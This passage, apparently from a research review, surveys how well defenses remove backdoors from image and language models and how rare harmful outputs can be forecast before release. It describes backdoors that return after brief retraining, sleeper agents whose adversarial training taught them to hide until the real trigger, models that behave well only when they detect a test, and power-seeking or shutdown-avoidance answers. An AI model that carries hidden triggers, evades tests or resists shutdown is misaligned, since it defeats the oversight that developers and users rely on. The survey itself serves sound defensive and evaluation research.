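Even if a defense stops every form of the behavior, a little retraining may bring it back. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers from which defenses had apparently removed a backdoor and briefly retrained them on a small set of images, a few of which carried the trigger. Two of the best defenses had reduced the ASR to a very low level, but after the retraining it was back to about 82% for one and 85% for the other. Classifiers that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same retraining, so those few images were not enough to teach the behavior from nothing, and the defended models must have kept part of it.

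Some defended models still had a low ASR after the retraining. When Min and colleagues gave the defender the true trigger and trained the classifier on triggered images with correct labels, the average ASR in one typical setting rose from 1.3% to 2.2%. Real defenders seldom know the trigger, so the researchers designed a defense that uses a reconstructed one. With that defense, the ASR rose from 2.2% to 4.6% in the same setting and from 1.6% to 7.5% on a harder set of images, where one attack reached 14%.

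To find out why most defenses failed, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each defended model with those of the original backdoored model. With the usual defenses, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the blend. With training on the true trigger, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. They attribute the difference to the usual defenses stopping at the first solution with a low ASR, which is still close to the backdoored model.

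Retraining requires access to the weights, which an attacker often lacks. Min and colleagues found that specially altered inputs could also revive the backdoor, raising the ASR of defended models by 66 percentage points on average. The same inputs had little effect on classifiers that had never been poisoned. The average ASR was 32% when the attacker had prepared for a different defense from the one used.

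Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) report an even larger effect in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They tested six defenses against seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The defenses had lowered the average ASR to 17%, but slightly altered triggers raised it to 94% when the attacker could read the model's weights and to 60% when the attacker could only send queries. But Zhu and colleagues also tried their method on classifiers that had never been poisoned.

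| Image set and attacker's access | ASR, defended models | ASR, never-poisoned models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, can read weights | 94% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, queries only | 60% | 57% |
| Tiny ImageNet, can read weights | 71% | 40% |
| Tiny ImageNet, queries only | 41% | 14% |

On CIFAR-10, then, most of the rise could come from image classifiers' ordinary vulnerability to small alterations rather than from a backdoor. The results on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, are much better evidence that part of the backdoor remained. An early version of Min and colleagues' altered inputs also fooled clean models, and they changed the method to prevent that, so their result is the more convincing of the two. A 60% success rate is equally bad for the people harmed, whatever causes it.

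Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the defended models. They identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger and scored how closely their activity matched that in the original backdoored model, from 0 (a clean model) to 1 (the original). Many models with an ASR near zero scored high. FST, a defense that resets the classifier's last layers, reduced the average ASR to 2.4%, but the neurons feeding into those layers still responded to the trigger much as before. The higher the score, the easier the backdoor usually was to reactivate. A defender can't normally calculate this score, because it requires the trigger and a clean copy of the model.

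These experiments used image models, and Min and colleagues left language models to later work. Kane and colleagues tested relearning in language models, but only with working backdoors, not ones a defense had treated. Someone who removes a backdoor from a language model could run the same comparison, with a never-poisoned model as the control.

How much a possible relapse matters depends on who can change the model. Customers routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own data, so an attacker who slips a few examples containing the trigger into that data might revive a backdoor that the developer reported as removed. If a developer keeps the weights private and allows no fine-tuning, only altered inputs remain a threat.

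### Triggers the defender doesn't know

The best-known attempt to train away a hidden behavior is the "sleeper agent" work of Hubinger and colleagues from January 2024. They planted backdoors in language models and then applied the safety training developers used at the time. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive training on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training.

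Adversarial training gave the most worrying result. Red-teamers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior and found near misses, which resembled the trigger without containing it. The researchers then trained the models to behave well on those prompts. This taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on near misses but still misbehaved on the real trigger. A defender who tested these models only on the red team's prompts would have seen the ASR fall sharply and concluded that the backdoor was gone.

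Hubinger and colleagues showed that standard safety training could fail to remove a backdoor, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that other training can succeed. In these papers, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, plant two such backdoors. During training they push the model's final-layer activations for the two triggers together, and the attacker's unknown trigger tends to end up in the same cluster. They then train the model to answer normally when it sees either known trigger. They tested this on a sentiment-classification task with three models and three kinds of unknown trigger: a single word, a phrase and a longer text. These are the ASRs for Mistral-7B, with ordinary fine-tuning on clean data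 for comparison:

| Unknown trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning on clean data | Lin and colleagues' defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 90.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Phrase | 96.6% | 22.8% | 9.2% |
| Long text | 100% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Mean | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |

Fine-tuning on clean data nearly eliminated the word trigger but had no effect on the long one, a difference hidden by its mean of 41.5%. Unlike Defense A in the earlier example, Lin and colleagues' defense weakened every trigger. Over all nine combinations of model and trigger, it cut the mean ASR from 96.6% to 4.4%, a reduction of 95%. The highest of the nine rates was the 9.2% in the table. This is good evidence that a defense can work on triggers it has never seen, but it isn't evidence of complete removal, since the phrase still worked on nearly one input in ten.

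*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly when this works, because it also reports cases where it doesn't. The researchers used six language models from three families, with up to eight backdoors in each. Two backdoors made the model switch to French or German, two made its text positive or negative, two made it write in capitals or lower case, and two made it print "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each backdoor had its own trigger of three rare words. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time, then measured the ASR of all the others on 1,000 texts.

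Training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore any one of the German, capitals or lower-case triggers also suppressed the French one. A control run with the same amount of training on clean text left every backdoor working, so further training alone does not explain the effect. The effect also crossed training stages in Gaperon, a model family whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during the original training. Removing one of these removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later.

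The two fixed-phrase backdoors mostly survived. In Llama-3.1-8B, their ASR stayed near 100% on average after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds, and removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. The same defense on the same model would therefore have worked against the French backdoor but failed against the "BOB" backdoor. Bouger and colleagues average over all the untargeted backdoors in some of their follow-up tests, which obscures this difference.

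Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how much each removal changes the activity of each part of the model when a given trigger is present. If removing backdoor X changes the model in much the same way as removing backdoor Y would, Y disappears too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and Y's remaining ASR averaged 0.93, and the ASR dropped sharply once the distance fell below a threshold. A defender can't use this distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the backdoor's trigger and a model from which someone has already removed the backdoor. Bouger and colleagues also point out that an attacker could evade this kind of defense by designing a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes.

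A simpler explanation may account for part of the effect. All eight triggers were strings of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore any such string. In one test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This test doesn't settle the matter, because it covered only one pair of backdoors, which the researchers had not picked for strong transfer. Their scoring could also make some removals look more complete than they were. For example, the capitals backdoor counted as having failed if the output contained even one lower-case letter.

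*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) varied the form of the trigger much more. Its unknown triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a grammatical pattern, each of which made the model comply with harmful requests. The defender's dummy backdoor used the made-up word "BadMagic" as its trigger. From the middle layers onward, triggers of different types shifted the model's activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The paper reports that removing the dummy backdoor substantially lowered the ASR of the unknown backdoors in several model families.

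The defender in these experiments knew the attacker's goal but not the trigger. The fixed phrases that survived in Bouger and colleagues' work suggest that this knowledge is important, because a dummy backdoor with the wrong aim may leave the real one untouched. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that the similar activations may partly reflect similar outputs. They measure ASR on 99 prompts and count any answer without a refusal keyword as a success, so nonsense would count as a successful attack and a harmful answer that opened with an apology could count as a refusal. Even if no attack succeeded on those 99 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the true ASR would be 3%.

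*BackFlush* (2026) likewise reports that adding harmless extra data to a backdoored model and then making the model unlearn that data eliminated the existing backdoors. It also found that backdoored models acquire a new backdoor more easily than clean models do, which could help detect backdoored models.

Together these papers are a real advance on 2024, when removing a backdoor generally required knowing its trigger. But each tests only a few backdoors, which researchers planted without designing them to resist the defense. If three randomly drawn triggers all failed after a defense, as many as 63% of similar triggers could still work, at 95% confidence. The next step should probably be the test Min and colleagues ran on image models, which retrains the treated model to see whether the unknown backdoor returns faster than a clean model would learn it.

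### How researchers test removal

Most evidence for removal comes from easier tests than these. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defense papers and found that over 73% of the defenses had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. The review's introduction says that researchers almost never test against attackers who know the defense, but by the review's own count, such an attacker was considered for about 58% of the defenses. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). The count doesn't show how strong those attackers were, and adaptive attacks on jailbreak defenses have varied greatly in strength.

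Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with 16 defenses, five attacks, four types of image model and three image datasets. On MNIST, the best defense kept accuracy at about 99% with an ASR below 10%. On ImageNet-1K, only one defense, Metasift, combined an ASR near zero with good accuracy, between 66% and 80%. The others either left the backdoor working or reduced accuracy to almost nothing. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Metasift left average accuracy at about 12%.

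The attack success rate (ASR) can be low because the model is broken. On CIFAR-100, with up to 1% of the training images poisoned, a defense called AIBD reduced the ASR to 0.1% or less, but the classifier then labeled only about 3% of ordinary images correctly.

The ASR measured after a defense also depends partly on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A low ASR in one run may therefore be a poor predictor of the result for the next model a developer treats. The researchers tested only image models and used each defense's default settings, which they admit probably made several defenses look worse than they could be with tuning.

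*TARE*, from October 2026, adds a control that most of this research lacks. For each poisoned classifier, it trains a second one with the same procedure and random seed but almost no poisoned images (ten at most), then applies the same defense to both. The main purpose is to measure how much the defense lowers accuracy in a model with no hidden behavior to remove.

| Defense | Accuracy lost by the poisoned model | Accuracy lost by its twin |
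|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |
| SAU | 1.4 points | 2.7 points |
| I-BAU | 3.9 points | 5.7 points |

SAU and I-BAU lowered the accuracy of the clean twins more than that of the poisoned models, so a loss of accuracy doesn't show that a defense has removed a backdoor. Gains in accuracy can also mislead. In BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, the classifiers for three attacks were undertrained, so almost any further training improved them. For one of those attacks, three common defenses raised the accuracy of the clean twins by 1.8 points on average. After *TARE* corrected the training schedule, the same defenses lowered it by 0.8 points. Two of the 48 defense papers that *TARE* examined had relied on the undertrained classifiers to claim that their method did not reduce accuracy.

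The comparison of accuracy doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone, and *TARE* doesn't claim that it does. The experiments also measured how often each defense brought the ASR to 5% or below. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a distillation method called NAD reached that threshold in all 33 trials against BadNets, an early attack that stamps a small patch on the image. Against four other attacks, the same three defenses reached it in only 1 of 69 trials. BadNets is one of the two attacks that researchers use most often to test defenses, according to Abad and colleagues. Even the BadNets result depended on how the poisoned classifier had been trained. With the schedule that undertrains classifiers, the three defenses reached the threshold in only 15 of 33 trials.

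The twins also provide a baseline for the ASR. Those that *TARE* accepted as clean still had ASRs of 0.6% to 4.5%, because any classifier sometimes mistakes an image for the attacker's chosen class. An ASR of 4% after a defense could therefore mean that the backdoor is completely gone or that a weak one survives, and only a comparison with the twin's ASR can help distinguish the two. Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make models forget particular training data, already uses a similar control, a model retrained from scratch without that data.

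### When a falling average is evidence of removal

A low ASR is evidence of removal only to the extent that a surviving backdoor would have produced a higher one. As a made-up example, suppose the ASR is below 5% in 95% of models whose backdoor was removed and in 90% of models whose backdoor was only suppressed. An ASR that low multiplies the odds of removal by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. If 90% of the cleaned models but only 10% of the suppressed ones would then resist a brief retraining, passing that test multiplies the odds by nine. Min and colleagues found a pattern like this, with a low ordinary ASR for all the defenses they studied and differences that appeared only after retraining.

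A defender who knows the trigger can gather the necessary evidence. The judge has to recognize the behavior in any wording, the model has to answer triggered prompts about as well as ordinary ones, and its ASR should match that of an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned, both before and after retraining. Training on the true trigger came close to meeting this standard in image models. If these conditions are met, a fall in ASR from 100% to 5% is strong evidence that this particular backdoor is gone.

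A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure the drop in attack success only on backdoors planted for the test. The result carries over to the attacker's backdoor if it is similar enough to the test backdoors inside the model, as the French and German ones were to each other. The fixed phrases in the same models show that the result may not carry over, and the defender can't measure the similarity without the trigger. A uniform drop across very different triggers and behaviors makes removal more plausible than the same average drop across variants of one trigger, but researchers are still inferring removal from the backdoors they thought to plant.

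## Can rare failures be forecast from tests that saw none?

A developer who can't be sure that a hidden behavior is gone may still want to predict how often it will appear after release. A confidence bound gives only a range of possible failure rates. After 1,000 tests with no failures, that range runs from zero to 0.3%, so the next 100,000 requests could produce anywhere from zero to 300 failures. Developers can try to narrow the range with forecasting methods that measure how close each test came to failing. People who score defenses by confidence bounds object that the narrower range depends on an assumption about prompts nobody has tested. Critics of output-only scoring expect that assumption to fail for the triggers that matter most.

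### Near misses

Forecasts rely on the elicitation probability, a prompt's chance of producing a failure on any one sample. If one prompt has an elicitation probability of 1% and another has one in a million, both will almost certainly pass when sampled once, so they look the same in a pass/fail record. But if the worst prompts in a small test reach 1%, a few prompts in a much larger set may well reach 10% or more, and there is much less reason to expect that if the worst reach only one in a million.

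Repeated sampling is a slow way to measure an elicitation probability, because a prompt that fails once in 10,000 samples needs about that many to produce a single failure. A tester who can see the probability the model gives each possible next token can instead choose one harmful answer in advance and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. This takes a single run of the model, but the result is too low because it leaves out every other wording of the answer. The tester can also supply the start of the answer and read off the probability of a telltale word. This gives higher numbers, but they apply only to attackers who can write the start of the model's answer.

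### Extending a line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so a line drawn through the scores can never predict a probability above 100%. Let S be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

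log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The forecast then takes four steps.

1. Compute ψ for all m test prompts and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Give the i-th highest score the share S = i / (m + 1), and fit a and b by least squares.
3. For the prompt that is one in n, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b) / a.
4. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

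(The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.06% and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 1.1%. For simplicity, we fit the line to these two points instead of ten, which gives an a of about −4.63 and a b of about −13.9. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts then adds 0.50 to the score.

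| Prompt | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.00 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.51 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.01 | 6.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.51 | 19% |

With the misprinted sign, the last forecast would be 99.6%.

If this line held for all prompts, a tester who sampled 1,000 of them once each would have a 94% chance of seeing no failure. A service that answered 100,000 such prompts would produce about six failures. That forecast is far more useful than the confidence bound of 300, provided the line does continue.

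### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They measured how likely each of four Claude models was to give one specific harmful answer to each prompt, then used small sets of prompts to forecast the highest probability in much larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

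Across tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, only 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. In absolute terms the average error was below two percentage points, but only because most of the probabilities were tiny.

The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not only the highest ones. This is an advantage for safety, where an underestimate is worse than an overestimate.

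The tendency to overestimate comes partly from step 2. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the highest of 1,000 scores depends on luck. On a logarithmic scale, it is on average about as rare as a one-in-1,800 score, but the method treats it as one in 1,000, so the line comes out too steep. In the example above, their correction factors imply that forecasts from different random sets of 1,000 prompts would average about 35% for the one-in-100,000 prompt, if the scores are averaged before being converted to percentages. The true value is 19%. They warn against treating the overestimate as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores used, how far the forecast extends and the model.

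Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that scored full answers instead of one fixed wording. They sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times on each of 10,000 prompts per substance and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a telltale word. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities of eliciting a harmful answer were much higher in this test, which leaves less room for error.

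Another of their experiments is closer to hidden behaviors because the system prompt acts as the trigger. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. In some tests, no system prompt made the bad answer more likely than not, yet the forecast of the highest probability in a larger set of prompts was still off by only 14 percentage points on average. Quiz answers are weak evidence of what a model would do in real work, but the result suggests that these behaviors become gradually more likely from one system prompt to the next.

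In all these experiments, the test and deployment prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, and leave that case to later work.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes small elicitation probabilities cheaper to measure. The tester draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each output to correct for the alteration. With k outputs, the estimate is

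(1/k) × the sum of [(probability under the original model / probability under the altered model) × the judge's mark].

Suppose the original model fails on one sample in 10,000 and the altered one on half of its samples. In 500 samples, the original has a 5% chance of failing at least once, while the altered model fails about 250 times. Those failures have an average weight of 0.0002, so the estimate of the original's failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. If all the failures had the same weight, matching this precision with the original model would take about five million samples. In practice the weights vary, and they vary more the further the altered model departs from the original, so using the altered model reduces the number of samples needed by much less.

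Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem of estimating such low probabilities and applied importance sampling to a model's inputs. They estimated how often small models would choose a particular next token after a random string of tokens. To establish the true rates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion strings. The rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. With only 65,536 runs, plain sampling almost never produced the token. Importance sampling, which favored strings that made the token more likely, gave much better estimates.

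In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and alter the model. They compare its activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly remove it, which makes the model answer harmful requests more readily. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

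Before testing that method, they measured how many of 313 harmful requests a model would eventually answer if someone kept asking without a jailbreak.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one deterministic try | After 10,000 random samples each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

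If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, false alarms alone would mark about 63% of the requests, because they accumulate over samples. The actual judge marked only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms explain at most a minor part of Llama's 74%, unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's answers. The table also shows that a single try is a poor measure of near misses. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the first column, but a persistent user would eventually get harmful answers to nearly three times as many requests from Llama.

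Elicitation probabilities can differ enormously between prompts with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without asking it to write jailbreaks. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion to 0.15% with the worst rewrite. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, so they checked by sampling the original models again and confirmed that the estimates had found real weak spots. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 tries per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewrites.

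They also used their estimates for 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than Jones and colleagues' task because a random split puts rewrites of the same request on both sides, and the formula doesn't extend the distribution beyond the worst prompt already measured.

The method requires access to the model's weights and examples of the behavior. It estimates the probability of the behavior on a given prompt, so it would correctly give a very low probability for a backdoored model on a prompt without the trigger.

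### Guaranteed lower bounds

An importance sampling estimate can be wrong by chance. Nazeri and colleagues propose a calculation for a single prompt that can't overstate the probability of a harmful answer. A model writes one token at a time, so its possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of any answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The probabilities of the harmful answers found by a search can't add up to more than the model's true chance of giving a harmful answer, because any the search missed would only increase the total. This holds however the search chooses which branches to explore. Their search follows branches that are fairly likely and whose activations resemble those of harmful answers.

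In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about 70 plain samples. None of those samples was harmful, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful response ran from zero to 5.2%. The tree search showed that this probability was at least four in ten million. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower bound was about two in a hundred trillion.

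These bounds are certain only if the judge labels outputs correctly, and the judge here was a list of forbidden words. They also hold only for the search's sampling settings, which limited the model to its ten or twenty most likely tokens at each step.

A lower bound can't certify that a model is safe. In the Llama experiment, the true probability could be four in ten million or 5%, which is more than 100,000 times as high. A bound close to zero may mean that harmful answers are very rare or that the search covered the wrong branches. The same search could in principle give an upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. But to certify a rate below one in a million, it would have to list harmless answers that together cover all but a millionth of the probability.

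A positive lower bound is still useful because it proves that the failure can happen, gives a minimum rate, and comes with actual harmful answers that a developer can use in training.

### When the test lacks a rare kind of prompt

The line through the ten highest scores describes the kinds of prompt that were in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum analyze what happens when deployment also contains a rare kind with much higher scores. If that kind makes up a share ε of all prompts, the chance that m test prompts include none of it while n deployment prompts include at least one is

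(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger that always elicits the behavior, and all other prompts follow the line in the earlier example. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including no trigger. If it includes none, the tester would forecast a highest elicitation probability of about 19% across 100,000 deployment prompts. The true figure would be 100%, and about ten of those prompts would set off the behavior every time. A better formula wouldn't help, because the scores of ordinary prompts carry no information about the trigger.

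A tester also cannot rule out this problem by checking that the test prompts resemble real ones overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, the highest scores in two sets of prompts can differ by an arbitrarily large amount even when the sets are almost identical by standard statistical measures of similarity. This is because a few unusual prompts determine the highest score but barely affect the overall similarity.

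They then tried the forecast on real conversations, using 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from a public collection. For eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, they measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast from 44 prompts was too low at some deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast fell furthest short, the true maximum was typically 5 times the forecast for Gemma 3 1B and 246 times for Gemma 3 27B, with the other models in between. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

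Those factors describe the worst deployment size for each model, and 44 prompts is a very small test. In a separate analysis of a similar score on one of the models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. In each case the deployment set was ten times the size of the test. So the forecast isn't consistently too low or too high on real prompts. A forecast can be too low because the test is missing a kind of prompt, or because the tail curves upward away from the line. A tester can look for curvature by making a forecast from part of the test and checking it against the rest, but that check won't reveal a kind of prompt missing from the whole test.

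### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They make the usual forecast from the small set, measure its error on the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

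A model could also become predictable by failing everywhere. In an early experiment without protection against this, the forecast error fell by almost 90%, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore allows only adjustments that would lower a prompt's score.

They tested it on a game in which Qwen3-0.6B must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimized attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Neither ordinary training to lower the risk nor a statistical correction of the forecast achieved a sixfold reduction. Before training with the new method, forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 57; afterward, they were off by a factor of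 less than two. The new method also reduced the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as ordinary training did.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a simulated world where an agent had to avoid rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training to improve the agent's performance. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Earlier runs on toxic prompts had shown much larger gains, but the trained models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, so the researchers don't count those results as evidence.

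The method needs examples of the rare kind of prompt during training. In one experiment, the small test sets contained only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment sets contained the other families. The forecast improved about as much as before, but training had used the same split, so it included the attacks missing from the test sets. A developer who doesn't know a trigger can't include it in the deployment sets. The method is therefore best suited to known types of failure that a small test is likely to miss.

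### Which hidden behaviors give warning

None of these papers tests its method on a planted trigger, so the conclusion for hidden behaviors depends on how the elicitation probability changes as a prompt gets closer to the trigger. If it rises gradually, some test prompts will be near misses, and their scores will rise toward that of a failure. This is true of the power-seeking answers that became more likely under some system prompts, and of imprecise backdoors, such as the version of Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter backdoor that sometimes misfired. Its misfires would show up clearly among the highest scores.

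Other behaviors appear without near misses. Mada's coding models, for example, added an extra line only to Linux kernel code. A forecast based on prompts without the trigger could be accurate for such prompts and still be useless for prompts that contain it.

A model's token probabilities can contain a trace of a hidden behavior even on ordinary text, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale model, but the trace doesn't show how likely the behavior is when the trigger is present.

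A defense can also lower the forecast risk without removing the behavior. After adversarial training, Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents misbehaved only on the real trigger, so the highest scores in a test of near misses would have fallen, and the forecast risk would have fallen too. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis also finds that training that lowers the scores of common prompts but not rare ones widens the gap that the forecast misses. A forecast made after a defense may therefore be less reliable than one made before it, even though it looks more reassuring.

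Wu and Hilton suggest a different approach for a model that behaves well only until it recognizes real use. The tester would choose a range of inputs wide enough that any real input could appear, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output over the whole range. This is easy for a date trigger but not for a secret phrase like Khilar's, which the tester would first have to find using importance sampling.

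Some methods can estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string computed from its input. Anyone can calculate the probability of a particular hash by treating the output as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it. Their own method of this type splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines parts from different inputs. This turns n real inputs into n² artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the rare output. In tests on models with at most four layers and single-token outputs, it did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

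## Which number should a release decision rest on?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even if tests can't establish whether it has a hidden behavior or how often one would appear. The best score for that decision depends mostly on who supplies the trigger, how many tries are possible, whether anyone can undo a failure, and whether the harms from separate failures simply add up.

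### Matching the score to the use

Ordinary users encounter a trigger by chance, while an attacker looks for one or already knows it. A model may also behave well only when it detects a test, in which case any real use can trigger the hidden behavior.

| Example | Source of the trigger | Tries | Can anyone undo a failure? | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant adds a useless line to some files | Chance | Millions | Yes, cheaply | Expected harm |
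| From a certain date, it writes insecure code for every customer | Chance | Millions within days | Yes, but not for everyone at once | CVaR of the total loss |
| A dosing tool recommends a fatal dose for a rare combination of illnesses | Chance | Thousands | No | Upper confidence bound × number of uses |
| Someone emails hidden instructions to a payment agent, which blocks a sender after three attempts | Attacker | Three | Usually | Best attack within three tries × loss |
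| Someone with many accounts wants instructions for a weapon | Attacker | Thousands | No | Union coverage at the full budget |
| Whoever poisoned a downloadable model knows its secret phrase | Attacker | One is enough | Depends on what the model controls | None based on outputs alone |
| An agent behaves well whenever it recognizes a test | The model | Every real task | Depends on what the agent controls | None based on outputs alone |

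The date trigger might have the same expected loss as the useless lines, but its losses would happen all at once. A company that can repair a hundred customers' code in a month may be unable to repair ten thousand customers' code in that time. Even if the dosing tool passed 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean about five fatal recommendations in 5,000 uses.

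These differences also determine how much testing a developer needs. Suppose a company expects 10,000 triggered requests a year, each failure costs $100 to repair, and it can accept $10,000 a year in repairs. It can tolerate a 1% failure rate, and 299 clean tests are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below that. Now suppose all 10,000 requests come from one attacker who needs only one success, and the harm from it can't be undone. To keep the chance of that success below 1%, the failure rate per independent try must be below about one in a million, which takes three million clean tests to show at the same confidence.

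For the cases in the last two rows of the table, more tests of the same kind would not help. The developer has to rely on evidence from the training data and the model's internals, or limit what the model can do. A bank that lets an agent move at most $1,000 a day caps the daily loss from every trigger, including those no tester has thought of.

One product can fall under several rows. The coding assistant could add useless lines by chance and also contain a secret phrase, so its developer needs more than one score. A good result on the first problem can't make up for a bad one on the second.

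### How the MLCommons benchmark averages

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for the industry consortium MLCommons in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They gave each model 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreaks. Eleven of the jailbreaks count in the results. The share of unsafe answers was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the rewritten ones. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the "resilience gap".

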